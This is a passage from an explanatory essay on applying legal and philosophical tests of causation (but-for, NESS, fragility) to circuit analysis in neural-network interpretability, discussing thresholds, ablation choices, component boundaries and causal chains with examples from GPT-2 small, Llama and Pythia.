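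In Beckers's definition, every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. This isn't true of the circuit version, because it treats a component that is off as contributing nothing. For Beckers, Q = 0 is a fact that can belong to a sufficient set. P = 1 isn't sufficient by itself, since Q could have been on, so Q = 0 is a cause of Y = 1, and S = 1 is a cause of Q = 0. Researchers who use the circuit version can reduce the risk of missing such causes by also noising each component separately. This takes only one run per component and would find S, unless a second component was also keeping Q off.

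### Small contributions and thresholds

Suppose ten components each add 0.1 to an output and an eleventh adds 0.01. If the effect is an output of at least 0.705, the eleventh component is a cause, because seven of the larger components reach only 0.7 and it brings them to 0.71. If the threshold is 0.75, it is not a cause, because seven larger components and the eleventh are not enough, while eight larger components are enough without it. If the threshold rises further to 0.805, the eleventh component is a cause again, because it brings eight larger components from 0.8 to 0.81.

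Graded scores don't necessarily help. Ten of the eleven components contribute 0.1 each to the output, and the eleventh contributes 0.01. At a threshold of 0.705, any eight components are sufficient and no seven are, so the smallest is interchangeable with the others. A Shapley value based on whether the output passes the threshold therefore gives each component 1/11. A Shapley value based on the output itself gives 0.1 to each of the ten larger components and 0.01 to the smallest.

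A drop added to a flood presents the same difficulty. Wright's approach to the effluent example lets a court describe a large contribution as "at least" some smaller amount. At a threshold of 0.75, a sufficient set could contain seven of the larger contributions, "at least 0.04" of an eighth, and the eleventh component's 0.01, which completes the total. Such descriptions make the eleventh component a cause at every threshold the full output can reach. The verdict no longer depends on the threshold, but every positive contribution counts as a cause, however small.

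A researcher who wants a shorter list could run the test at many thresholds and report how often each component qualifies. In this example, the ten larger components qualify at every threshold up to the full output of 1.01, and the eleventh qualifies at about 11% of them. These frequencies reflect the difference in size without depending on a single threshold, though the researcher still has to choose the range of thresholds.

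### Describing the effect more finely

Another way to handle redundancy is to describe the effect so precisely that no contributor is redundant. If the effect is the exact output, removing any contributor changes it, so the but-for test is enough. Philosophers call such an event "fragile" because any change in how it happened would make it a different event.

David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation had trouble with cases like Suzy's and Billy's rocks, and Patrick Williamson has suggested solving them with extreme standards of fragility. Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, defends Lewis's view that such standards let in too many spurious causes, and also argues that they don't solve the original problem. Suppose Billy's rock disturbs the air as it flies past the bottle, so that one splinter lands slightly to the left.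 Under such standards, Billy is a cause of the exact shattering that occurred, even though his rock missed. So is a passer-by whose body exerts a minute gravitational pull on both rocks.

A smooth version of the toy circuit OR has the same problem:

Y = tanh(3A1 + 3A2)

The function tanh levels off near 1. With one input on, Y is about 0.995, and with both on it is about 0.99999. An exact description of the output therefore correctly makes each input a but-for cause. But if a third component adds 0.1 to the sum inside the brackets, ablating it changes Y by about 0.000002, so it becomes a but-for cause too. To exclude it while keeping A1 and A2, a researcher has to choose how large a change must be to count, which brings back the threshold problem. In a real transformer, nearly every component would qualify, because an activation on a given prompt rarely equals its ablation value exactly.

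The proposal also fails when redundancy is perfect. In BACKUP and in OR with its hard cap, ablating one cause leaves Y at exactly 1, so no description of the output alone reveals a difference. The researcher would have to describe the effect as "Y turned on by P". That is like describing a death as "death by two bullets", where both bullets are necessary only because the description already names them as causes.

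An exact description of the effect is appropriate when the question is about an amount. The negative name movers are as necessary as the name movers for a logit difference of exactly 2.57, so these inhibitors count as causes of that effect.

### Ablation values and the boundaries of components

Some ablation values never occur in the network. Mueller describes two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. If a set of components is sufficient only when these two neurons are set to the centre, its sufficiency may depend on how later layers respond to a state they never normally receive. Taking ablation values from a single corrupted prompt ensures at least that the network can produce each individual value.

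The choice of corrupted prompt still matters. Head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small ranks second by noising when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this head and three others with a similar role fall outside the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the original names. Both prompts are natural sentences, but the swapped one still repeats a name, so it barely tests the heads that detect repetition.

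Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how such choices affect circuits built from gradient-based edge scores. On the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When they replaced mean values with values from corrupted prompts and changed nothing else, the circuit shrank to 16 edges, all among the original 28. When they also took the median of the scores across prompts instead of their sum, the circuit had ten edges, only three of them among the original 28. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so none was clearly better by this measure.

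The same switch from mean to corrupted values changed only one edge on subject–verb agreement. But those circuits disagreed with the model on about three-quarters of prompts, so their stability isn't very reassuring. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise and found that the circuits changed with the amount of noise. They recommend repeating the search with different interventions and reporting how much the circuit changes. This would be sensible for a NESS test too, because its results also depend on the ablation values.

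How a researcher divides a circuit into components can change the test's verdict even when the ablation values stay the same. Suppose a researcher studying TWO-OF-THREE treats A1 and A2 as one component, perhaps because they are heads in the same layer and the study compares whole layers. The merged component is sufficient without A3, and A3 isn't sufficient alone, so A3 belongs to no minimal sufficient set and the test no longer counts it as a cause.

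Testing A1 and A2 separately restores A3, but a large network always has a finer level, and searching it takes more computation. Testing layers may miss redundancy between heads, and testing at either level may miss redundancy between neurons. Mueller asks researchers to state what they are treating as a component, which at least lets readers see what the verdict depends on. Running the test at two levels of detail would show whether a particular verdict changes with that choice.

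### Chains of local causes

Mueller uses a story by Ned Hall to show how joining causes into chains can go wrong. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking kept the hiker alive, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have been in no danger without it.

The but-for test does not yield this verdict, because the hiker would have lived either way. The NESS test does, and Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition does not, just as in the case of Billy's treatment in hospital.

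Mueller expects but-for dependence to break down along most chains in a neural network. Halpern has shown that dependence carries over from A through B to C if A can set B to any of its possible values and every path from A to C passes through B. A single neuron is unlikely to meet the first condition, because many others also influence B. The second usually fails too, because each layer offers as many parallel routes as it has neurons. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a suitable bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much. This argument is based on the structure of networks, and Mueller calls for research into how often interpretable bottlenecks exist. In the meantime, Mueller advises researchers to read each edge of a circuit as a purely local claim and to assume nothing about components that no edge connects.

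Keeping only the components that measurably affect the output would be a simpler precaution, but Mueller's case study shows that it can leave out part of a mechanism. Marks and colleagues had studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list by predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. They worked with features, patterns of activation that a separately trained tool extracts because they tend to have a recognisable meaning. Their circuit combined a mechanism that copies from earlier lists in the text with one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism began at a feature in layer 3 with no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain how the model recognised a sequence.

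Mueller then repeated the search to explain the activation of that feature instead of the model's answer. The new circuit contained features and edges missing from the first. In layer 0, some features detected particular numbers. They fed layer 1 features that detected runs of numbers in any order, which fed layer 2 features that detected increasing runs. A parallel chain started with features that detected commas and ended with features that detected the elements of comma-separated lists of numbers. The layer 3 feature therefore seems to respond mainly to numerical sequences, so it may not work on days of the week.

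The case study covers one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. It also shows a drawback of keeping local links, because the new circuit included features for citations with a number in square brackets. These probably reflect the many citations in the test prompts and do little to explain how the model counts.

A frozen NESS test would have the same trade-off, because each cause it finds becomes the next effect to explain, so the list of causes grows with every round. Mueller suggests using more varied prompts, so that features tied to one kind of text fall below the threshold, and checking the result on new data that differs in controlled ways. Keeping only the components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model. For predicting the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, Mueller recommends keeping at least some of the local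 links.
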